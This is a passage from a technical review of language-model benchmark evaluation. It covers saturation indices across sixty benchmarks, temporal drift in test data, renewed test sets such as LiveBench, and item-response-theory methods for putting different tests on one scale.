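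Both collections also use the same questions, which people asked in 2023 and 2024. The comparison therefore doesn't cover new vocabulary in queries, unlike tests such as LongEval, which change the queries as well as the documents. It also doesn't rule out contamination, because a model trained on these Stack Overflow questions would have an advantage on both collections. Thakur and colleagues expect FreshStack to become contaminated over time and plan to add new subjects.

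One year of changes in one subject is limited evidence for tests that are ten or twenty years old. Programming documentation may also be an unusually favourable case, because a function that disappears from one toolkit often survives in another. Kuissi and colleagues point out that on Wikipedia the correct answer can change, and testers would then need to rewrite the key facts before judging the documents again.

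## Sixty language-model benchmarks: age, size and saturation

The FreshStack comparison followed one test for a year. Akhtar and colleagues compared sixty language-model benchmarks of different ages, sizes and designs to find out how many no longer separated the best models and what those had in common. They rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends heavily on one setting in their formula and applies only to the leading models of the time.

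### Choosing the benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues read 61 reports on new models, published between January 2022 and November 2025 by major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The developers used 190 benchmarks in these reports. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then searched for more multilingual and open-ended benchmarks so that they would have enough of each kind to compare. The final sixty were between 1 and 114 months old and had from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items each.

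TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, the question sets with expired answers, are all in the sample. CoNLL-2003, the word similarity sets and MTEB are not, so the results apply to them only by analogy. The sample also favours tests that stayed in use, because an old test that developers dropped before 2022 was unlikely to appear in five later reports. The dropped tests are probably among the most saturated.

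### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated, not saturated, if the top models are statistically indistinguishable but score well below the highest attainable score. Stagnation can end when a better kind of model arrives. They illustrate this with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, looked stagnated when Akhtar and colleagues collected its scores. The top five models were within 1.1 points of each other but scored only about 79%.

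Scores can also plateau well below 100% because errors in the benchmark prevent better models from scoring higher. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training compute. From 2022 to early 2025, this limit hardly moved on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics. One of the stable four was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the estimated limit was 42% for models trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That limit applies to models trained with that much compute and not to the test itself, since the leaders that Akhtar and colleagues list for GPQA's Diamond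 subset score between 83% and 88%.

### From five scores to an index

The saturation index needs only the number of items, n, and the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅. The first step is to replace n with a smaller "effective" size, n^α. The default α is 0.5, which gives the square root of n. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is then

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α}.

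Dividing the gap by this standard error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is

S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, below 0.3 low, below 0.7 moderate, below 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top-ranked model scored 99.2% and the fifth-ranked 98.2%. The effective size is √500, or about 22 items, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. The 1-point gap is therefore 0.30 standard errors, and the saturation index is exp(−0.09), or 0.92. Of the sixty benchmarks, 14 had a very high index, including MATH-500, and another 15 had a high one.

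Akhtar and colleagues shrink the test size because a few of their benchmarks are enormous and would otherwise all get an index near zero. This makes the sixty values easier to compare, but it doesn't match how sampling noise behaves. Grouped items do justify some reduction. In DROP, the reading test in which grouping tripled the standard error, 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, but the default formula counts them as 98.

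### What the effective size does to the labels

Suppose the top five scores on a test run from 92% to 90%. The table shows the index for tests of four sizes, first with the default effective size and then with all items counted.

| Items | Index, default (α = 0.5) | Index, all items (α = 1) | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 (very high) | 0.78 (high) | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 (very high) | 0.09 (low) | 1.6 |
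| 10,000 | 0.78 (high) | almost 0 (very low) | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.46 (moderate) | almost 0 (very low) | 15.6 |

With 10,000 items, a 2-point gap between the first and fifth models is 200 questions, or nearly 5 standard errors even without pairing, so this test separates them easily. The default still rates its saturation as high because it is calculated as if the test had 100 items.

The same recalculation is possible for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues present as examples:

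| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index, default | Index, all items | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | almost 0 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | almost 0 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | almost 0 | 8.7 |

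By default, three of the five have high or very high saturation. With all items counted, only LiveBench does, and only just.

Counting all items while keeping the same labels would instead understate saturation, because luck alone creates a gap between the best and worst of several models. If five equally good models took a test and their luck was independent, the best would beat the worst by about 1.6 standard errors on average. That gap gives an index of 0.07, or "low" saturation, even though the models are equally good. Luck would produce a gap of more than 2.7 standard errors only one time in twenty, so 2.7 is a reasonable threshold for a real difference. By that standard, LiveBench and MATH-500 no longer separate their first and fifth models, LiveCodeBench barely does, and the other two clearly do.

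The default labels agree fairly well with this for tests of a few hundred items. At about 440 items, the boundary between moderate and high saturation falls at 2.7 ordinary standard errors. At 10,000 items it falls at 6, so a test can be labelled highly saturated even when its leaders can be ranked with confidence. At 30 items it falls at 1.4, so a test that can't separate its leaders may not get the label. The headline count therefore probably includes some large tests that can still separate their leaders and leaves out some small ones that can't.

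### How far the headline count can move

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the index depends on their choices. They compared the default, which uses the top five models and α = 0.5, with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Changing α leaves the order of the benchmarks fairly stable but changes most of their labels. Setting α = 1 counts every item, which can only lower the index. Only 11 of the sixty benchmarks keep their label, and the other 49 drop by at least one level. Setting α = 0 treats every test as a single item, which can only raise the index. The 14 benchmarks already at the top level stay there, and the other 46 move up.

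Akhtar and colleagues point out that most changes are between neighbouring levels and conclude that the underlying signal is stable. That is a fair conclusion about the ranking, but the claim that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" depends on the labels, and a different α could have made that share much smaller or much larger. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has already reused the default α for seven more benchmarks, all of them for writing.

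The index also has no separate measure of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the highest attainable one, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. In practice, the index therefore measures stagnation. For a given gap, it even falls as scores approach 100%, because s(1 − s) shrinks. With 10,000 items, leaders at 51% and 49% give an index of 0.92, while leaders at 98% and 96% give only 0.50, even though the second test has far less room for improvement.

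### Age

Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average saturation index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. Akhtar and colleagues call the trend modest and not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 9 of 21 young benchmarks and 12 of 22 old ones. If those are the counts, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in their survey of evaluation and safety research, *EvalSafetyGap*, regard the trend as suggestive but not as evidence of a law of benchmark ageing.

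Age did better in a regression that predicted the index from all the recorded properties. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors, and the model explained 88% of the variation. Part of that close fit may be overfitting, because the model used about ten properties, some of them combined into interactions, and only sixty benchmarks. Testing it on other benchmarks would show how much.

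Popularity did not explain the link with age. After adjustment for age, neither a benchmark's citations nor the number of developer reports that used it was significantly associated with saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of optimisation against a fixed test push the top models' scores together, but acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. An equally simple explanation is that older tests were easier from the start because researchers wrote them for weaker models. Since a snapshot compares different tests of different ages, following the top five scores on the same benchmarks over several years would help to separate the two explanations.

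Old leaderboards may also stop receiving new scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores for MATH-500 or MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions from 2020. Developers may skip a test because it no longer separates good models, because of its cost, or because they prefer to advertise other results. Whatever the reason, the index for that test is then still based on an earlier set of leading models.

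### Test size

Larger tests had lower saturation, and this link also held in the regression. Part of the link comes from the way the index is calculated. With scores fixed at 92% and 90%, the default index falls from 0.98 to 0.46 as the test grows from 100 to 100,000 items. Regressing the index on test size would therefore show a link even if the spread of the leaders' scores were unrelated to test size.

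Akhtar and colleagues draw on the regression to recommend larger tests. That advice is still sound, because more items reduce noise, but the regression isn't independent evidence for it. Testing whether leaders bunch together less on larger tests would require predicting the raw gap, s₁ − s₅, from test size and the level of the scores.

### Private data, answer format and curation

Keeping test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but Akhtar and colleagues had only eight private benchmarks to compare with 52 public ones. If half of all private benchmarks were saturated, the share in a sample of eight would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so even a large benefit could go unnoticed.

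Keeping test data private is also meant to prevent contamination, which is a separate problem from saturation. The leading models can score close together on a private test simply because they are all good at the task, and those scores are more trustworthy than equally close scores on a public test. The result is therefore an argument against expecting secrecy to keep a test difficult, but not against using private data such as RTEB's.

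Saturation was also about the same for the 28 benchmarks with a closed answer format, such as multiple choice, and the 31 that require free-text answers. The 16 multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than the 44 in English only, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 21 months older, so people had had more time to find their faults.

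The evidence for expert curation is more favourable but still thin. Experts wrote 24 of the sixty benchmarks and crowdworkers wrote 18; 13 combined human and automatic work, and 5 were fully synthetic. The expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples. But MATH-500, which they also list as expert-written, has a saturation index of 0.92. Their formula and listed scores give an index of about 0.80 for GPQA Diamond, another expert-written test.

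Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a theoretical reason why expert writing should help. In their model, the discriminative power of an item is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z runs from 0 to 1 with the item's exposure through contamination or deliberate optimisation. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. As c rises, easy items stop separating the leaders, and only items near the new frontier still do so. Few people can write such items, so replacing them becomes more expensive. The argument is plausible, but Esposito and Zhang do not test it on benchmark scores. It also implies that what keeps a test useful is the difficulty of its items, whoever wrote them. Experts can write easy questions as well.

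### Leaders against older models

All of these results compare leading models with each other. An item that every leader answers correctly can't rank them, but it still separates them from an older model that gets it wrong. On MATH-500, for example, the five leaders from 2025 are within a point of each other, while the best model in the original paper, a version of GPT-2, scored 6.9%. The fifth of those leaders scored 91 points higher than GPT-2, a gap of about 15 standard errors even with the enlarged noise of the saturation index. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem of MATH-500, so some of those 91 points may reflect memorization. The saturation index can't be used to estimate how many, because it measures only how close the leaders are to each other.

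*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures a benchmark's discriminative power as the standard deviation of scores among models released within a set time of each other, and counts the benchmark as saturated when this approaches zero. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The choice of window matters because the same test can show almost no spread over a few months but a very large one over several years.

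Ulurmak and Kurban likewise conclude that a saturated benchmark may remain useful as a coarse filter, though it is less useful for ranking models that perform similarly. A coarse filter may be enough to distinguish representations developed a decade apart, if the older one scores well below the ceiling.

This matters for the advice to retire saturated benchmarks, which Akhtar and colleagues also give. Once developers retire a test, they stop running new models on it, so its old scores can't be compared with newer ones. They could instead stop using the test to rank models but still run each new model on it once, to allow comparison with earlier generations.

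### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, the top models may score close together near its ceiling because they have mastered the task, which is a sign of progress. Saturation is a problem when models' scores converge because the test is too noisy or too narrow to show the remaining differences between them. Akhtar and colleagues consider it worst on benchmarks with known faults, because it can create false confidence that the models have the ability being tested. Forty of the sixty benchmarks have documented faults.

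A high score also shows mastery only of the material in the test. The best taggers can find names in CoNLL-2003's news stories from 1996, but their scores on those stories were a poor predictor of how well they would do on news from 2020.

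## Test sets split by date or renewed, and how to compare scores across them

CoNLL-2003 and its 2020 counterpart let researchers compare two dates 24 years apart. If every test item has a date, they can make the same comparison year by year or even month by month. In the fullest version of this time-split design, they train one copy of a network on text from each period, test every copy on every period, and enter the scores in a grid.

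Comparing the copies on one test period shows whether training text from a closer date helps, because all the copies answer the same items. Comparing one copy's scores across test periods is riskier, since later items may simply be harder or easier. For this reason, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues kept the test period fixed in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021). Agarwal and Nenkova object in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) that a fixed test period can't show whether a model gets worse after its release.

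Someone comparing two representations can get around this problem by subtracting one model's score from the other's in each test period, then comparing that gap across periods. A change in difficulty that affects both models equally doesn't alter the gap, at least while neither model is near the maximum score.

### Predicting words in later text

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a language model with 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text. One copy's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. They tested how well both copies predicted the words of 24,000 other articles from those two years. On one news collection, the outdated copy had a perplexity of 22.45 and the current one 21.11, a difference of 6%. On a larger collection the difference was 16%, and it grew with each month after the outdated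 copy's text ended. A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity overall but became outdated just as fast. By late 2019, the smaller model with current text had lower perplexity than the larger one.

New words explain only part of the outdated copy's extra loss. Lazaridou and colleagues list 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were frequent in the test articles but absent from the older text or at least five times rarer there. These words make up 87,636 of roughly 13 million words in the test, or 0.66%, and the outdated copy's perplexity on them was 110. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so the outdated copy's extra loss across the whole test was ln(22.45/21.11), or 0.062 per word. Even if the current copy had predicted all 287 words perfectly, they would account for only 0.0066 × ln 110, or 0.031, of that. At least half of the extra loss must therefore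 come from words already in common use, whose contexts had changed.

A language model can use context within an article to make up for missing knowledge, which a static vector can't do. The outdated copy's perplexity on a new word was 695 at its first occurrence in an article but 76 at the second, if the first was still within the model's memory.

Whether older training text lowers a model's score depends on whether the task supplies the answer. When Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held a government office in 2019, models were less accurate the earlier their training text ended. But on a reading test with news articles from 2009, models trained on text up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 of 0.47, because the answers were in the articles.

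### From word prediction to tasks

Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for eight tasks, using labelled examples from different periods. They fitted a line to the scores to estimate how many points the model lost for each year between the training and test data. The loss was 7.72 F1 points per year for identifying a politician's party from a tweet, 0.96 for sorting names in tweets into types, and 0.26 for predicting the rating in a restaurant review.

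The party result is extreme, and changing language is only one possible reason. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. A classifier that had learned the old proportions would score lower even if nobody had changed their wording. The underlying GPT-2 was the same throughout, so all eight results concern the age of the labelled examples. Training GPT-2 further on unlabelled text from the test period helped much less than using labelled examples from that period.

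Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, separated these two effects by varying the months of the training and test data. For each of 36 months, they trained BERT further on a million Reddit comments about news. BERT predicted hidden words better when these comments came from the test month, with a perplexity 1.03% lower than after training on comments from all months. But this did not help it identify which of five political forums a comment came from. When the labelled examples also came from the test month, BERT scored 46.12 after further training on that month's comments and 46.02 after further training on comments from all months.

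Names accounted for 37% of the improvement, more than any other kind of word. Most of the names with the largest gains, such as Brett Kavanaugh, the Supreme Court nominee, appeared in more than one of the forums, so fitting them better did not help tell the forums apart. The two representations tied at 46 points, far below any ceiling, even though they differ in how well they fit current language.

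### GloVe and RoBERTa on six years of tweets

The grid of Agarwal and Nenkova bears most directly on old and new representations. For named entity recognition, they used 2,000 labelled tweets from each year between 2014 and 2019. One tagger combined character-based vectors with the GloVe vectors that Pennington and colleagues had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and the other used RoBERTa-large. These are the F1 scores after training on the 2014 tweets:

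| Test year | GloVe | RoBERTa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 55.18 | 67.48 | 12.30 |
| 2016 | 56.22 | 69.41 | 13.19 |
| 2017 | 55.09 | 68.30 | 13.21 |
| 2018 | 51.06 | 67.82 | 16.76 |
| 2019 | 54.10 | 77.79 | 23.69 |

A test made of tweets from 2015 ranks RoBERTa and GloVe correctly but shows only about half of the gap found in 2019. Most of the gap's growth comes from RoBERTa's score, which rose by 9.6 to 10.0 points between the 2018 and 2019 tests, while GloVe's rose by only 1.4 to 3.0. RoBERTa's gain was nearly the same whichever year's tweets it had trained on, so something about the 2019 tweets must have suited it. The higher length limit that Agarwal and Nenkova mention is a poor explanation for the jump, because Twitter introduced it in late 2017 and the 2018 tweets were already longer.

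RoBERTa's training text runs to February 2019 and GloVe's to 2014, so later information is an obvious possible reason for their different results. Results for three sizes of BERT trained on the same text suggest that it isn't the whole reason. Between the 2015 and 2019 data, the smallest model's score rose from 59.3 to 60.0, the middle one's from 64.1 to 65.6, and the largest one's from 64.7 to 71.7. The date of the training text can't explain why only the largest model gained so much, although a larger model may also have retained more about recent names.

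Pretrained vectors, whether older or newer, help limit the drop in performance on later text. When Agarwal and Nenkova started from random vectors, the F1 of the 2014 tagger fell from 21.8 on tweets from 2015 to 10.1 on tweets from 2019. RoBERTa's performance still declined on a task of assigning *New York Times* articles to sections. After training on articles from 1987 to 1989, it scored 84.2 on articles from the next three years and 78.2 on those from 2002 to 2004.

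Fresh labelled examples can raise scores as much as a new representation can. The next table gives scores on the latest test period for each task. Truecasing means restoring capital letters.

| Task | GloVe, oldest labels | GloVe, newest labels | RoBERTa, oldest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 54.1 | 63.0 | 77.8 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 42.8 | 64.7 | 73.9 |
| Newspaper sections | 68.4 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
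| Truecasing | 93.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 |

On newspaper sections and truecasing, GloVe trained on new labels ties with RoBERTa trained on old ones. A fair comparison of the two representations would train both on labelled examples of the same age.

### Larger grids and newer models

Margatina, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift*, built DynamicTempLAMA, a test that a program can regenerate for any period from the public database Wikidata. It turns dated facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___." They tested 11 existing versions of RoBERTa, each trained further on tweets up to a different quarter between late 2019 and mid-2022.

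The newest version gave the correct answers the best average score in all 13 quarters, including those before 2020, so a matching date was not what mattered most. Lower is better on this measure, and the newest version's score was 13.0 lower than the oldest version's on facts from late 2019 and 13.9 lower on facts from mid-2022. Only the 0.9 difference between those two gaps depends on the period. The rest is a general advantage, probably because the newest version was trained on far more tweets. Most facts in the test also stay the same from one quarter to the next. On the small group of updated facts, the versions did tend to do best in their own quarter and worse in the following one.

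In the largest recent study, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on the same amount of text from each year of three web collections, which start in 2013 and run as late as 2025. For each test year, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on that year from the loss of every other model, to correct for some years being harder to predict. The remaining loss grew steadily with the number of years between training and test text. It was also larger when models were predicting text from after their training year than from before it.

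Röttger and Pierrehumbert had found the same asymmetry. They attribute it to names entering the news in a burst and then fading slowly, so later text still mentions a name that earlier text could not. A newer representation therefore loses little on an old test, while an older representation loses a lot on a new one. The retrained ELMo fits this pattern, since it lost almost nothing on the 1996 news and gained a lot on the 2020 news.

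These web collections date each page by the year a crawler found it. *TiMoE* (2025), which describes a model assembled from parts trained on successive periods, points out that a slice for one year also contains much older writing. This makes the effect of time look smaller, although changes in the crawl can make it look larger. For example, Common Crawl extended its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in one of the three collections doubled.

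Thomas and colleagues also measured how long a test remains useful for choosing between two representations. For each cutoff year, they trained one set of models on all web text up to that year and another on only the last five years. Testing on text from the most recent year correctly predicted which would do better in the following year in 97% of cases. With five-year-old web text, this fell to 51%, about chance. For medical abstracts and scientific papers, five-year-old text worked about as well as recent text.

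For finished models, the effect is smaller. Across 19 open-weight models and 12 dated test sets, the average of all earlier years differed from the next year's score by 3.1 points, while the latest year's score alone differed by 2.0. This can still change which model is chosen. On a task of sorting scientific papers by title, the average over earlier years favoured Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3 32B with step-by-step reasoning was the best model in 10 of them.

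Better predictions of scores do not always mean better rankings. In the monthly data, predicting from the previous month's score instead of the long-run average reduced the error by 20%. After Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all models shared, the reduction was only 3%, and the previous month's score was worse than the long-run average at picking the best model. Much of the month-to-month change in scores comes from changes in difficulty that affect every model.

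### LiveBench and LiveCodeBench

A time-split test can use old items if they have dates. A renewed test set gets new items at regular intervals, mainly to limit contamination. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) takes its questions from recent mathematics competitions, abstracts of scientific papers, *Guardian* articles, film synopses and public datasets. It has about 1,000 questions, all with answers a program can check. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of them, and the new questions stay private for a month.

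White and colleagues limit the amount of testing by keeping only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard. Running 50 models on 200 new questions each month requires 10,000 answers. Many questions are easy to produce because a program can insert spelling mistakes into new abstracts or generate new logic puzzles. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, reports that the leaderboard data covered 58 models and 21 datasets by May 2026. However, Akhtar and colleagues' comparison of the top five models showed that renewing the questions has not kept the leading models distinguishable.

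LiveCodeBench, a programming test, takes its problems from coding contests and keeps the old ones, each with its release date, so users can choose which months to count. The public leaderboard that Thomas and colleagues used covers 28 models and 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A model's scores differed by about 8 points between consecutive months and by about 19 points between months a year apart. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, found that versions of LiveCodeBench still separated the best models in mid-2026, while the older HumanEval had largely stopped doing so.

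Splitting a test by month leaves few problems in each part. A score on a month with 32 problems has a standard error of up to √(0.25/32), or 8.8 percentage points, and the last month on that leaderboard has only 12 problems. Pooling several months reduces the noise but makes it harder to tell when scores change.

Renewing a test also removes the fixed standard for comparing scores over time. White and colleagues prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks, so the test gets harder by design, and a score of 65% doesn't mean the same thing from one year to the next. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that each LiveBench release fixes its tasks and scoring so that models can be compared on equal terms. This works only within a release. Older models leave the leaderboard, so researchers might never run them on the new questions, in which case there would be no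 common score for comparing one generation with the next.

### Later information or a better representation

Fresh items can favour the model with the later training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, because that model may have seen the item itself, the events behind it, or more text from around the same time. A film synopsis from last spring can give it all three advantages. A lead on newly generated logic puzzles is better evidence of a better representation, because a later cutoff doesn't help with them in any of these ways.

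Counting only items newer than both models' cutoffs rules out contamination, but the model with the later cutoff is still closer to the test in time. The published cutoffs can also be wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates where a model's knowledge ends, cites earlier work that traced differences between stated and actual cutoffs to old pages in new web crawls and to duplicates that filtering had missed. It also checks for several partial cutoffs in one model, because coverage may thin out in stages. A margin of some months after the stated cutoff is therefore sensible.

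Old scores can mislead even without contamination. When Thomas and colleagues restricted LiveCodeBench to months after each model's cutoff, the latest month's score still predicted the next month's with 39% to 49% less error than the average of earlier months did.

The most direct way to isolate the effect of later information is to train the same network several times on text with different end dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve English models of the same size, each trained from scratch on Wikipedia and news up to a different year from 2011 to 2022. To isolate the effect of the representation, one can train different networks on the same text, as in the French comparison of ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3.

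Liu and Ritter's published scores allow a rough division of this kind. On the 2020 news, RoBERTa-base leads the original ELMo by 6.05 points. Training ELMo on newer text closes 3.71 points of that gap, or 61%. The remaining 2.34 points come from RoBERTa's design and its much larger training collection. The division could be different if it started from a RoBERTa trained on ELMo's older text, because changes in network and text can reinforce each other, as they did for the French encoders.

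Where retraining is too expensive, testers can give both models the relevant article with each question. If the newer model's lead then disappears, it came mostly from having later information. Questions that recur for many years allow another check. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) introduces ChronosAlign, a set of about 26,000 questions with dated answers from 2010 to 2025. A tester could compare two models first on years that both training texts cover and then on later ones. The newer model's later cutoff alone can't explain a lead in the earlier years, but it probably explains any additional lead in the later ones.

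### Putting different tests on one scale

Designers of school examinations have long faced the problem of comparing pupils who sat different papers, and one of their tools is item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how quickly P rises from there as ability increases. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and two models have abilities of 0 and 1. The item separates them well if a is 2, because their chances of a correct answer are 50% and 88%, but less well if a is 0.5, because their chances are then 50% and 62%.

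The formula can compare scores from different tests if something connects the tests. Suppose an older model scored 50% on an old test and a newer model scored 50% on its replacement. Both models also answered 100 anchor items, which belong to both tests, and the older model scored 50% on these while the newer one scored 73%. For simplicity, assume every item has a discrimination of 1 and every anchor has a difficulty of 0. A model's ability is then ln[P/(1 − P)], which is 0 for the older model and 1.0 for the newer one. The newer model got half of the replacement items right, so their difficulty must also be about 1.0, and the older model would score 27% on them.

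This link has a margin of error. An ability estimated from n anchors has a standard error of 1/√[nP(1 − P)], which is 0.20 for the older model and 0.23 for the newer. The standard error of the difference is 0.30, so the newer model's lead of 1.0 is clear, but its true size could be between about 0.4 and 1.6.

When two tests share no items, researchers can run the same few models on both. Those models' scores show how much harder one test is than the other, and researchers can then convert every other model's score. Liu and Ritter used this design, running the same taggers on both the old and the new test.

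In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), Vania, Htut and colleagues applied item response theory to 29 English test sets, using 18 Transformer models' answers to individual items. Some sets, including the reading test Quoref and the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, still separated the strongest models of the time, while others, such as the inference sets SNLI and MNLI, no longer did. Eighteen models is a small sample by the standards of educational testing, so the estimates for single items must be rough, but averages over thousands of items are steadier.

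The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of individual items. It gives each benchmark one difficulty and one discrimination, and each model one ability, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) at 150.5, with a range of 147.4 to 157.3, and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) at 161.3, with a range of 158.4 to 170.3. Both ranges extend further above the estimate than below it, as one would expect for models near the ceiling of many benchmarks, where a high score rules out low ability but doesn't firmly limit how high the ability could be.

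Giving each model a single ability assumes that the better of two models should be better on every benchmark, apart from noise. DeBERTaV3 beats BERT on GLUE but does much worse on retrieval, so a single number can't describe both results. Knowledge of recent events causes the same problem, because a model can gain it without improving at anything else. Estimating separate abilities for older and newer items would show this, but each estimate would have a larger margin of error.

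Hudson combines 452 benchmarks without estimating their difficulty. His method treats each benchmark as a series of matches won by the higher-scoring model and updates ratings as in chess, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 30. He weights each benchmark by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how widely the scores of the ten best recent models spread, how many recent models have taken the test, and how new those models are. A test with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. These weights suit a bank choosing among current models. They suit comparisons between generations poorly, because they give little weight to the saturated benchmarks that both old and new models have taken, which are needed to link the ratings of the two groups.

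### Old items as anchors

Old test sets are a natural source of anchors because results for earlier models already exist. An anchor must be an item that both generations sometimes get wrong, but it doesn't have to separate the best current models. If the newer model scores 98% on 100 anchors, the standard error of its ability is 0.71, compared with 0.20 at a score of 50%, and matching that precision would take about 13 times as many items. When the two generations are too far apart for one set of anchors, testers can link them through models of intermediate strength. Each link adds error, so four independent links with a standard error of 0.30 each give a total standard error of 0.60.

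Anchors must keep the same difficulty for both models, and old items often do not. Suppose the newer model in the earlier example has memorised 20 of the 100 anchors and gets all of them right. Its anchor score rises from 73% to 78%, and its estimated lead from 1.0 to 1.3. If the official answers to those 20 items are instead out of date, and the newer model is marked wrong on all of them, its score falls to 58% and its lead to 0.3. These errors carry over to the replacement test, where the older model's predicted score falls from 27% to 22% in the first case and rises to 42% in the second. Adding more anchors with the same share of bad ones reduces the noise but not the bias.

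Testers can check for drift by estimating the lead separately on different groups of anchors. In the example, the 80 sound anchors still give a lead of 1.0, while the other 20 give a different one. Removing those 20 corrects the link. If expired answers caused the drift, updating the answer key would also correct it. But this check fails if all the anchors have drifted by the same amount. The formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty, so it can't distinguish a model that is more able from one for which every anchor has become easier because the whole set leaked. Using anchors from several sources, some of them private, makes such a uniform shift less likely.

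An old model whose files have not changed can also serve as the link. The GloVe vectors of 2014 cannot have learned from a test written in 2026, so contamination cannot raise their score, but they lack newer words. Suppose a tagger using them would score 50% on a new test if its vocabulary were complete, but missing words make it fail a tenth of the items. Its score drops to 45%, and the test appears 0.2 units harder than it is. The ability estimate for every newer model that took only the new test is then 0.2 units too high. Scoring the items with new words separately avoids this, because the link then uses only items whose words are in both models' vocabularies.
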